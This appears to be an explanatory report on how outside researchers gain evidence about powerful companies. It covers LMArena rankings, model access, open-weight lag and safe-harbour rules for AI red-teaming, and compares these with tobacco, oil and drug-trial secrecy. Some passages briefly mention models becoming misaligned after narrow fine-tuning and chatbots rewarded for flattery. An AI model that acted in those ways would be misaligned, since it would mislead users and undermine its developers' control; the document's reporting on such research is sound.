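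LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine.

LMArena is probably right that luck matters less once a released model collects new votes. But a company that tests 27 versions also learns what voters like, and that advantage lasts. LMArena thinks this is good because it helps companies find their best models. It may help users less, since voters may reward flattery as well as accuracy. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, complained that LMArena's first reply ignored the main objection, that companies could hide every score except the best.

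Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. When the researchers trained a model largely on such data, its success rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that the test had only 500 questions and used an AI judge instead of human voters. It also said that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

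By September 2025 LMArena had changed its policy. It now discloses that any developer may test several versions, marks a new model's score as preliminary if the votes were cast before its release, and lists the models it has retired. It still shares private test results only with the developer, although Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish them all.

The study shows how competition can inform the public. Cohere began asking LMArena questions in 2024 because one of its models was appearing less often than its rivals' models, and it learned about the private testing from the answers. An academic group with no model on the ranking would have had less reason to ask. The finding is about how good models seem rather than how dangerous they are, but buyers and journalists rely on such rankings when no company publishes comparable results.

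### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What researchers can find out | What they cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers through an API | How a model responds to questions they think of | Why it responds that way, or what other people ask it |
| Fine-tuning through an API | How new training changes its behaviour | What changes inside the model |
| Open weights | Which internal components affect its behaviour, and how it changes during fine-tuning | Which original training data were responsible, or how most people use it |
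| Training data and internal records | How the company's training shaped the model, and what unreleased models and agents do | How users fare after a conversation ends |

Researchers outside the companies can normally get only the first three. They can sometimes study the effects of training data by training their own models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which Tice and colleagues compared four different sets of original training data. Models trained on each of the four sets became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. But nobody outside OpenAI can check which parts of GPT-4o's training data made it vulnerable.

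Findings about one model may also be wrong for another, so researchers who want to know how a closed model behaves have to test that model. Someone who had tested only the smaller open-weight models with insecure code would have concluded that the effect was rare or absent, even though it was strong in GPT-4o.

A company can also withdraw API access. OpenAI stopped letting new customers fine-tune its models on their own in May 2026, and existing customers will lose the option on January 6, 2027. OpenAI gave no reason in its notice. On January 14, it will also remove GPT-4o and customers' fine-tuned versions of it from the standard API. Outsiders will then be unable to repeat Betley's experiment on the original model unless OpenAI makes an exception. DeepSeek, by contrast, cannot withdraw models that people have already downloaded.

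### How far open-weight models lag behind

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which no closed model had been clearly better. This test is lenient because an open-weight model can pass with a slightly lower score. If the open-weight model has to score higher, Epoch AI's average rises to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index of abilities, just below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier.

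Open-weight models may lag closed ones by more than six months. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. Epoch AI also cannot count closed models that companies have not released. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months.

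Outsiders can now retrain a more capable model by using open weights than by using OpenAI's API. GPT-4.1 was the largest OpenAI model the public could fine-tune, according to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026). It scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's index, 14 points below the open-weight model Kimi K2.6.

A lag of a few months matters most when a danger is new. Millions of people may start using a closed model on the day of its release, while outsiders who need its weights have to wait for an open-weight model with similar abilities before they can start their research. Betley's group reported emergent misalignment nine months after OpenAI announced GPT-4o, and Schreiber and Goldstein's broader test took another 15 months. If researchers could find a closed model's fault only by looking inside a model of similar ability, the wait would add four months to the time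 the research takes. By the time they published, the company might have replaced the closed model several times.

Outsiders also depend on companies to keep releasing open-weight models. Alibaba has released the weights of many of its Qwen models, for example, but offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API. If the companies that release the best open-weight models all did the same, the lag would grow.

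### Terms of service and the safe harbour letter

To test whether a model would help someone make a weapon, a researcher has to ask it for that help. The company may see this as misuse and close the researcher's account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) warned that rules against misuse were discouraging honest safety research. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) In an article with the same title for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they explained that companies could suspend or even sue researchers, and often offered no formal way to appeal.

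More than 200 people, including Percy Liang of Stanford and the journalist Julia Angwin, signed an open letter in 2024 asking companies to give researchers a safe harbour against both lawsuits and suspensions, ReadWrite reported. They also wanted a proper way to report faults. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance said that researchers could influence companies only through "gotcha" moments that embarrassed a company in public.

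Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection at the time. The protections each has granted since are hard to compare. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) examined the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The restrictions varied substantially in strictness and specificity, and caused particular difficulties for research on security, psychology and society.

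A company that wants to protect researchers can adopt HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, which commits it to exempting good-faith AI research from conflicting terms and not taking legal action over it. The researcher has to report the work to the company. OpenAI and Anthropic have given some invited evaluators much more access than the letter asked for, but this does not protect researchers they haven't invited.

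Companies have some reason to be cautious. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked accounts whose users' work could have supported biological weapons development (Scripps News, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). The people in its case studies were working scientists who had got around its regional restrictions. Anthropic said it could not be certain whether they intended harm.

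Companies also block people by mistake. In November 2026, someone claimed that OpenAI had banned their account after they used its coding tool to examine the software in Samsung televisions, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied that people should not lose their accounts just for this kind of work. He said the blocks were largely accidental and that OpenAI was fixing the problem.

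Matt Brown, a security consultant who had run into similar restrictions, said they were encouraging him to invest in his own hardware and in other models. He used GLM-5.3 to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor attached to his propane tank. Open weights let him keep doing that work even if a company closes his account, but he would still need an account to test that company's closed models.

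## Tobacco companies and the science of smoking

Without help from tobacco companies, outside researchers established that smoking causes lung cancer. They needed hospital patients, death records and a few interviewers, none of which the companies controlled. But the companies had their own evidence about nicotine, addiction and cigarette design, and most of it stayed secret until the 1990s.

### Doll and Hill's study

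Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors thought better diagnosis explained the rise, while others suspected air pollution or tobacco. Earlier research had pointed to smoking, but *Medicine and the Public* explains that statistical correlations carried little weight as evidence at the time. In February 1947 the Medical Research Council, a British public body, held a conference that led to a much larger study.

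Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published the first results in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950). Doll worked in the council's statistical unit, and Hill was a professor of medical statistics. They asked twenty London hospitals to notify them of patients with cancer of the lung, stomach or bowel, and four hospital social workers interviewed these patients about their smoking. For each patient with lung cancer, the social workers also interviewed a patient without cancer, of the same sex and similar age and usually in the same hospital. This gave Doll and Hill two groups of 709 people to compare.

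About 80% of British men smoked in 1950, according to *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005), so Doll and Hill's study needed many patients to find enough non-smokers. They counted anyone who had ever smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year as a smoker. By that definition, two of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men without cancer. The odds of having smoked were (647/2) ÷ (622/27), or about 14 times, as high among the men with lung cancer. Because the disease is rare, this ratio is also a rough estimate of how much smoking multiplied the risk. With only two non-smokers in the cancer group, the true figure could be from about three to 60.

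The amount people smoked also mattered. Among the male smokers, 26% of those with lung cancer smoked the equivalent of 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of those without cancer.

The interviewers nearly always knew which type of cancer a patient had, so they might have recorded heavier smoking for people with lung cancer. Doll and Hill could check this because the interviewers had wrongly believed that 209 other patients had lung cancer. If the interviewers had been exaggerating, their records would have shown these patients smoking as much as the real lung cancer patients. Instead, the smoking recorded for them resembled that of the other patients without lung cancer.

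Lung cancer could not have caused the smoking, because the patients had started smoking before their symptoms appeared. Doll and Hill could not think of anything that would make people both smoke and develop lung cancer 20 to 50 years later, and concluded that smoking was an important factor in causing the disease. They also reported that inhaling the smoke seemed to make no difference, which did not fit their conclusion. A later study of more than 30,000 British doctors confirmed their main finding, according to *Evaluating intrinsic and non-intrinsic cancer risk factors*.

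Researchers could study chatbots in a similar way without seeing any company's usage records. They could ask people in hospital with psychosis how much they had used a chatbot, then compare their answers with those of similar patients on other wards. Cause and effect would be harder to tell apart, though, because people who are becoming ill may turn to a chatbot.

### What the companies knew

The companies knew little about lung cancer that the public could not have found out. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research for the company and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. *Reader's Digest* had already reported on such research in a 1952 article, "Cancer by the carton".

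In January 1954 R. J. Reynolds and other companies published an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer. The companies also said they considered people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". The advertisement ran in more than 400 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million readers, according to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares how tobacco and technology companies have funded universities.

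The companies had a greater lead over outsiders in their knowledge of nicotine. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer, wrote in an internal memo that "nicotine is addictive". A committee advising the Surgeon General, the US government's leading spokesman on public health, was then reviewing the evidence on smoking. Brown & Williamson had access to unpublished research on nicotine but did not give it to the committee. The Surgeon General's report of January 1964 called smoking a habit rather than an addiction, and his office did not call nicotine addictive until 1988. The committee used a narrow definition of addiction, so it might have reached the same conclusion even if it had seen the research.

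In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Thirty-seven years after Yeaman's memo, in 2000, Philip Morris became the first major tobacco company to admit that nicotine was addictive, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018).

Outsiders could buy cigarettes and test the smoke, but they had no full list of tobacco additives until 1994, when the industry published one with 599 ingredients. Philip Morris later published its own research on the safety of additives, called Project MIX, in peer-reviewed journals. *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives* (Wertz, Kyriss and colleagues, 2011) compared those papers with the company's internal documents and concluded that readers could not take the research at face value.

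### How the documents came out

In 1994 someone leaked confidential Brown & Williamson documents to Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco. Glantz deposited them in the university library so that other researchers could read them. *The move to open* recounts that the tobacco industry sued, but the university won, and lawyers then used the documents in American states' lawsuits against the companies.

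The 1998 settlements with tobacco companies required them to disclose more documents, though settlements often end the disclosures begun by a lawsuit. Minnesota and a health insurer made the major companies release millions of pages, which went to archives in Minnesota and Guildford, England. In November, the largest companies reached the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* explains that this agreement required companies to put their documents online and keep adding to them until 2010. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* reports that litigation has made more than 47 million pages public.

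Although long, the released record is incomplete. Tobacco companies had a history of destroying documents, and they still withhold some as legally privileged or trade secrets. Japan Tobacco did not take part in the Master Settlement Agreement, so outsiders know much less about that company. The disclosure rules covered documents that companies had produced in lawsuits, so somebody had to sue them first.

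In March 1997, before the 1998 settlements, Liggett broke with the other cigarette companies by admitting that smoking was addictive and caused cancer, and by agreeing to hand over documents. Liggett, an American company far smaller than Philip Morris, wanted to escape lawsuits it could hardly afford. An industry with more companies might have included more in that position. But Liggett had kept quiet for decades while the lawsuits were less of a threat, so one additional company was not enough to inform the public sooner.

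### The industry's research committee

Tobacco companies also influenced what the public knew by paying for research. In 1954 the heads of the largest American companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John Hill, who ran a public relations firm. Hill persuaded them to support science rather than shun it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. The committee hired Robert Hockett, who had been the first scientific director of a similar body in the sugar industry. The committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

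By 1986 the council said it had spent more than $130 million on independent research, which had produced nearly 2,600 papers. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that much of the research was good, but most of the money went to subjects unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers, who often made the funding decisions, rejected proposals that treated smoking as dangerous or nicotine as addictive. They preferred basic research on cancer, or studies that might show another cause of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

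The public could get the wrong impression from such a programme even if every paper in it were accurate. Suppose a council receives 100 good proposals, 20 of them about smoking and disease, and funds only the other 80. Nobody has to falsify a result or suppress a finished trial, as drug companies did. Scientists who might have studied smoking work on something else, and readers see 80 sound papers on other subjects and other possible causes of disease. The companies could also point to the grants as evidence that they took health seriously. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi over harm from cigarettes, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that had received the council's money.

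The council could not stop governments from funding research on smoking, although its members tried to influence that funding. Abdalla and Abdalla cite documents from 1995 showing that Philip Morris and R. J. Reynolds worked with politicians to cut off federal funding for Glantz, who had received the leaked documents in 1994.

Concentration probably made the committee easier to run, since a few chief executives could agree on a common message and share the cost. But it did not let them control the evidence on lung cancer, which Doll and Hill had gathered with public support and published before the committee existed. The committee's main achievement was to make well-supported findings seem doubtful.

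The Master Settlement Agreement dissolved the council and two other industry research bodies. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* describes how, in 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler barred American tobacco companies from recreating them. Her court found that the industry had conspired to deceive the public. But in September 2017, Philip Morris International backed a new research funder, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* treats the foundation as a present-day example of the industry producing ignorance.

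### Exxon's climate projections

The oil company Exxon, now ExxonMobil, cast doubt on climate research even though its own scientists had reached similar conclusions. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared 16 projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. The projections had an average skill score of 67%, where 100% means a perfect match and zero means no better than assuming temperatures would stay the same. Independent projections from the period averaged 69%. Exxon had little secret knowledge of how fast the world would warm, since five of the 12 documents containing its projections were peer-reviewed papers and outside scientists were publishing similar results. But in 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well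 enough "to make reasonable predictions". The harm therefore came mostly from the doubt Exxon spread rather than from missing research. Two of the three researchers have advised on lawsuits against oil companies, which gives them an interest in the result, but other scientists can check their comparison because the documents and temperature records are public.

### Technology companies' money in universities

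Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies' funding of universities resembles the tobacco industry's, and could bias research on the ethics of AI. They used the websites and published CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto to check who had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Professors counted as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on ethics or fairness between January 2015 and April 2020.

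The last column of the table gives a range because some professors' funding could not be determined. The result would be the lower figure if none of these professors had company funding and the higher figure if all of them did.

| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, among known cases | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% to 73% |
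| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% to 74% |
| Published on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% to 71% |

The table does not establish Abdalla and Abdalla's claim that most AI ethics faculty look to technology companies for money. The share who had received company money could be as low as 39%, and a single award years earlier was enough for a professor to count. Professors who had published on ethics were no more likely to have received company money than AI professors in general. The companies may simply have been funding AI research, including some by people who also wrote about ethics.

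Of the 33 ethics professors with known histories, 32 (97%) had some financial tie to a company when the count included funding during graduate study and past work, such as internships. That share is probably too high, because one line on a website can confirm a tie, but ruling out every tie requires a complete history. Professors without ties were therefore more likely to be classed as unknown. Even if none of the 16 unknown professors had a tie, the share would still be 65%. Mohamed Abdalla, one of the study's two authors, had been an intern at Google.

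These numbers support a limited version of the comparison. Many academics who study the effects of AI have received money from companies with an interest in what they find, and the tobacco council's record is good evidence that funders can steer research without corrupting individual papers. Outsiders also have trouble finding out who pays for what, since the funding of 44% of the professors was unknown. Abdalla and Abdalla want every researcher to publish their funding sources.

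The comparison is weaker on whether company money changed anyone's research. Abdalla and Abdalla did not test whether funded professors chose different questions or reached conclusions more favorable to companies than unfunded ones did. Universities kept publishing on ethics and bias after companies had lost interest, which would be surprising if company money largely decided what academics study. Abdalla and Abdalla would reply that the influence is subtler, since they think the dominant view in the industry encourages academics to treat fairness as a mathematical problem and ignore broader objections to a technology.

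"The Grey Hoodie Project", a paper comparing large technology companies with tobacco companies, acknowledges that it cannot prove that technology companies intend to influence academics. Historians know what the tobacco industry intended because lawsuits exposed its internal documents, and no comparable archive existed for technology companies. Leaks provided some evidence, including Google's instructions to "strike a positive tone", but those were for the company's own researchers rather than academics.

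Abdalla and Abdalla also acknowledge that four elite universities may not represent the rest, that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that an algorithm's effects are harder to identify than deaths from smoking. They made the comparison partly to provoke a negative gut reaction, because academics who read early versions had trouble believing that funding could bias them. This reaction may make readers more alert to conflicts of interest, but it could also make them assume bad intentions that nobody has shown.

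Abdalla and Abdalla argue that tobacco money distorted medical research even though medical journals had peer review. They were answering those early readers who thought peer review already protected research from its funders. Peer review does offer only limited protection, because reviewers can find mistakes in a paper but cannot review a study that nobody paid for.

Another difference is that technology companies did not fund academics mainly through one joint council, as the tobacco industry did. A technology company may pay for criticism of a rival. Google once dismissed a critical group's research on the grounds that the software company Oracle funded the group. Abdalla and Abdalla cite this as evidence that Google believes funding can bias research.

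Even academics who refuse the companies' money may need their permission to study AI systems. Doll and Hill could interview patients without a tobacco company's consent, but researchers need the developer's consent to examine a closed model's training or usage records. Abdalla and Abdalla therefore want laws that make technology companies give independent academics access to their systems. They also want people who study the effects of the companies' products to be financially independent.

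## Drug companies and unpublished trials

Tobacco companies could sell cigarettes without first showing anyone what smoking did to people. A drug company has to test a new medicine in clinical trials and show the results to a regulator before it can sell the drug. In these trials, some patients usually get the drug and others get a placebo (a dummy treatment). Doctors mostly learn about trials from medical journals, so the regulator may know a good deal about a medicine that doctors do not.

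### 74 trials of antidepressants

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to register every trial they intend to use to get a drug approved. Before the trial, the company writes down how it will collect and analyse the data and names a primary outcome, the main measure of whether the drug works. Afterwards, it must report the result on that measure and give the raw data to FDA statisticians, who reanalyse it. The company cannot drop a disappointing trial from the FDA's records or switch to a more favourable measure.

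Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues used these records to check what the journals had published. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008), they searched for articles on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. If they could not find an article, they wrote to the manufacturer before counting the trial as unpublished.

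| FDA's judgement | Published accurately | Published as if positive | Unpublished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | – | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |
| Total | 40 | 11 | 23 | 74 |

The journals covered 51 of the 74 trials and presented 48 of those 51 (94%) as positive, while the FDA had judged only 38 of the 74 (51%) positive. Someone who read every article would have learned of disappointing results in only three of the other 36 trials.

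In each of the 11 trials published as if positive, the drug had failed to beat the placebo convincingly on the primary outcome. The articles highlighted a different, favourable result instead. Nine left out the primary outcome, and two gave it less prominence. This is misleading because a trial that measures many things will probably find something good by chance. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking effective on any one measure, it has a 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%, chance of looking effective on at least one of ten independent measures.

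Turner and colleagues expressed each drug's benefit as an effect size, the difference between the average scores of the drug and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much patients' scores vary). The average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.31 means the average patient on the drug did better than 62% of those on placebo, compared with 66% for an effect size of 0.41 and 50% for a drug with no effect.

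Unpublished trials account for somewhat more than half of the exaggeration. The published trials alone had an average effect size of 0.37 by the FDA's figures, and selective reporting within the articles raised it to 0.41.

All 12 drugs still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined the FDA's results for each one. A drug that works can fail a single trial, so the missing trials did not show that antidepressants are useless. But doctors were weighing side effects against an inflated benefit. Researchers who relied on the journals would also have planned trials that were too small. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so someone who expected an effect of 0.41 when the true effect was 0.31 would recruit only about 57% of the patients needed.

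Turner and colleagues could not establish whether companies had withheld disappointing results or journals had rejected them as dull. They also excluded articles covering several trials at once, so some trials they counted as unpublished may have appeared in those articles.

Concentration does not explain the missing results well. The 12 drugs belonged to seven companies, and every drug had at least one trial that was missing from the journals or that an article made to look positive. Each company controlled the trials of its own drugs, however many competitors it had.

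The FDA's reviews of the four newest drugs were on its website, and colleagues of Turner's had obtained the others under the Freedom of Information Act. But a busy doctor was unlikely to request old statistical reviews from the FDA before prescribing Prozac.

### Newer antidepressants

In a follow-up study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, and journals reported all of those accurately. Of the other 15, journals reported seven accurately, six were unpublished, and two appeared only in a joint article that emphasised a positive combined result.

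The share of unsuccessful trials with accurate articles had therefore risen to 47%, from 11% for the older drugs. (The 11% is the follow-up's figure, based on four of 37 trials. The 2008 paper's figures give three of 36, or 8%.) The journals still exaggerated the newer drugs' benefit, with an effect size of 0.29 compared with 0.24 in the FDA's data. That gap disappeared when the researchers included only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

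Five of the six unpublished trials tested one drug, vilazodone. Journals had published its two successful trials, but the FDA also knew about five unsuccessful ones.

The follow-up lists no public registry number for eight of the 30 trials, including all six unpublished ones. The 22 registered trials were all published in a journal in some form. Registration may have made it harder to leave a trial unpublished, but the unregistered trials may just have been older, from a time when companies were under less pressure to publish.

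### Tamiflu

Tamiflu, also called oseltamivir, is a flu drug made by the Swiss company Roche. Governments bought large stocks of it from about 2005 because they feared a bird flu pandemic. The United States had nearly $1.5 billion worth before swine flu spread in 2009. Britain bought almost 40 million units between 2006 and 2013 for £424 million, according to the National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013).

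Governments hoped that Tamiflu would prevent complications such as pneumonia, keep people out of hospital and save lives. In *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012) traced most, and perhaps all, official claims of these benefits to a single 2003 article supported by Roche. The article combined ten of Roche's own trials. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, only two of them had appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

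The FDA knew about the same ten trials but concluded that Roche had not shown that Tamiflu reduced complications. It approved the drug in 1999 but made Roche state this on the label, and in 2000 it cited the company for claiming otherwise. Yet the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services, said Tamiflu would cut hospital admissions and save lives. The label was public, but outsiders could not see the full trial reports they needed to judge whether the FDA or the department was right.

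British officials also knew that the evidence was weak. A government review around 2008 found no published evidence that such drugs reduced deaths and very little that they reduced complications or hospital admissions. The government's scientific advisers, relying partly on unpublished evidence, still recommended assuming that the drugs would cut both admissions and deaths by 40% to 50%. The health department used this assumption to justify enlarging the stockpile.

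### Requests for the full reports

In 2009 researchers from the Cochrane Collaboration, a non-profit network that reviews medical evidence, were updating their review of Tamiflu and asked Roche for its data on the ten trials. That December Roche promised in the medical journal *BMJ* to make the "full study reports" available within days. It then provided about 3,200 pages, which were only part of the reports.

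A clinical study report is the detailed account of a trial that a company writes for regulators. It can run to thousands of pages and includes the original plan, the planned analysis and tables of results. Cochrane's reviewers wanted these reports because journal articles had left out information they needed, including serious adverse events in some trials.

Doshi and colleagues later published Roche's reasons for refusing, with their own replies:

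| Date | Roche's reason | The reviewers' reply |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | Another group was starting a similar analysis | Roche could share the data with both groups |
| December 2009 | The reviewers would not sign a confidentiality agreement | They would have had to keep the data secret, and even the agreement's existence |
| August 2010 | Some of the reviewers lacked independence and rigour | Roche did not answer a request for specifics |
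| January 2011 | The reviewers had all the data they required | Trial plans and records of changes to them were missing |
| April 2011 | Assessing detailed data was the job of regulators | Independent reviewers assess the same benefits and risks, so they need the same details |

One of Roche's requests was reasonable. In August 2010 it asked to see the reviewers' plan for analysing the further trials they had requested. Reviewers with a lot of data can pick the results that suit their argument, just as a company can. The reviewers published their plan and sent it to Roche that December, but Roche still did not give them the reports.

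They got further with the European Medicines Agency, which approves drugs for use across the European Union. A freedom of information request in 2011 produced tens of thousands of pages. But the agency did not have full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them. Roche's statement that full data were available to regulators did not mean that regulators had them.

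Britain's medicines regulator told Parliament that European regulators had received all the information on Tamiflu. Cochrane then sent the Public Accounts Committee a list of the gaps. The committee's *Lack of consensus over how well Tamiflu actually works* (2014) criticised the confusion over who had seen what and a five-year delay. Richard Bacon, a committee member, complained that companies were "routinely and legally" withholding full trial results from doctors and researchers.

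GlaxoSmithKline, which makes a similar drug called Relenza, handed over its reports in early 2013. Roche had done the same by September, after what *Cochrane review questions effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors* (Torjesen, 2014) described as a four-and-a-half-year battle by the reviewers and the *BMJ*. GlaxoSmithKline's example may have helped persuade Roche, as may the bad publicity.

### What the 2014 review found

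*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) analysed 20 trials of Tamiflu, with 9,623 participants, and 26 trials of Relenza. Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3. It also reduced the risk of developing flu symptoms when taken as a preventive. But the drug caused nausea in one extra adult in 28 and vomiting in one extra adult in 22.

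The trials showed no significant effect on hospital admissions. The true effect could be anywhere from almost one fewer admission per 100 adults treated to almost one more. Few people in the trials went to hospital, so even a fairly large relative reduction would have been hard to detect.

The result for pneumonia depended on how the trials recorded it. Across all the adult treatment trials, Tamiflu prevented about one case for every 100 people treated, but many of these cases were reported by patients and not confirmed by any test. In the five trials that used a more detailed form, the effect was not statistically significant. None of the treatment trials reported whether Tamiflu reduced pneumonia confirmed by X-ray. Jefferson and colleagues concluded that the trials could not settle whether Tamiflu reduces complications.

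The full reports changed the estimated benefit more for complications and hospital admissions, the main reasons for the stockpiles, than for symptoms. They also showed that Roche had run 20 suitable trials without properly establishing whether the drug prevented pneumonia, so disclosure could not settle that question. Outsiders had suspected secrecy, and they could not be sure that the problem was partly neglect until they had seen the reports.

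### Replies to the review

Roche said the review's methods were "often unclear and inappropriate" and that its conclusions could have serious consequences for public health. It stood by its data and the decisions of health agencies around the world.

Other researchers objected that Cochrane had analysed everyone who entered the trials with flu-like symptoms, including many who turned out not to have flu. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* points out that a drug designed to attack the flu virus should help only people who have it.

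*Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (2015), by Joanna Dobson, Stuart Pocock and others, analysed the records of individual patients in Roche's trials. According to an NHS summary of the paper, the drug shortened symptoms by 25.2 hours in patients with confirmed flu and by 17.8 hours in all patients. Infected patients who took it were also 3.8 percentage points less likely to need antibiotics for a chest complication, and less likely to go to hospital. However, according to the summary, the measure of chest complications was non-specific and was not one of the study's main predefined outcomes.

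Roche funded the reanalysis through a foundation, but neither had a role in the analysis or the decision to publish, according to the acknowledgements that CEBM (2015) reproduces.

The two analyses agree closely on how much Tamiflu shortens symptoms. About two thirds of the patients had flu. If the drug shortened their illness by 25 hours and did nothing for the others, the average reduction would be roughly 17 hours, which is what Cochrane found. Cochrane's figure is more useful to a doctor who cannot test patients for flu. The reanalysis is more useful to someone planning for a pandemic, when a larger share of people with symptoms will have flu.

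The reanalysis's findings on complications are less certain. Cochrane found that patients on Tamiflu were about 8% less likely to show a large rise in antibodies, a sign of infection. If the drug affects who counts as infected, the infected patients in the two groups may not be comparable. This is unlikely to have affected the results much, since 66% of the Tamiflu group and 68% of the placebo group counted as infected.

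Some evidence also suggests that Tamiflu saves lives. Fierce Pharma's *Roche's $1.5B Tamiflu pandemic FCA suit drags* cites a Roche-funded study of 29,234 hospital patients with swine flu, in which Tamiflu and similar drugs reduced the risk of death by 19%. But the study combined data from ordinary treatment rather than from trials, so patients who received the drugs may have differed from those who did not.

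The National Audit Office judged that stockpiling was probably worthwhile even on more cautious estimates of the benefit, because a severe pandemic would do so much damage. Carl Heneghan, one of the Cochrane reviewers, went too far when he said a year later that the British money had been "thrown down the drain". The government could reasonably have bought a drug that might not work, but it should have told the public how uncertain the benefit was.

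Tom Jefferson, who led the Cochrane review, also sued Roche on behalf of the American government, alleging that the company had misled the government into buying Tamiflu. A judge let the case proceed in September 2020, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCA Suit Alleging Manufacturer Fraudulently Induced HHS to Stockpile $1.4B of Tamiflu* (2020). Bloomberg Law's *Hoffmann-La Roche Whistleblower Drops Tamiflu Fraud Suit* (2023) reported that Jefferson asked to drop the case in July 2023 and Roche agreed, so the allegation remains unproven.

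### Registration, results and full reports

Public registration addresses the problem of unpublished trials. Before a trial starts, its organisers list it on a public website and state what they will measure. Outsiders can then tell if results are missing or if an article highlights a different outcome from the one originally planned.

The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 an international group of medical journal editors announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. In 2005 registrations rose by 73% in five months, according to Turner and colleagues. The editors had no legal powers, but companies wanted to publish their successful trials in good journals and had to register trials before they knew which would succeed.

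Registering a trial does not make its results public, so a 2007 American law that made registration compulsory for many trials also required companies to post basic results, whether or not a journal published them.

The diabetes drug Avandia shows why posted results matter. In 2004, as part of a lawsuit, GlaxoSmithKline agreed to put details of all its trials online. Outsiders could then combine results from many trials, so they didn't need a single conclusive one. Between 2005 and 2007, analyses of Avandia trials increasingly pointed to heart problems, and Doshi and colleagues consider the posted results critical to that discovery. European regulators suspended the drug in 2010.

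Basic results still leave out a lot. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes a German comparison of how completely documents from 268 studies reported 12 important details, such as the primary outcome and harmful effects. Full study reports gave complete information on 90% of these details, registry entries on 51% and journal articles on 46%.

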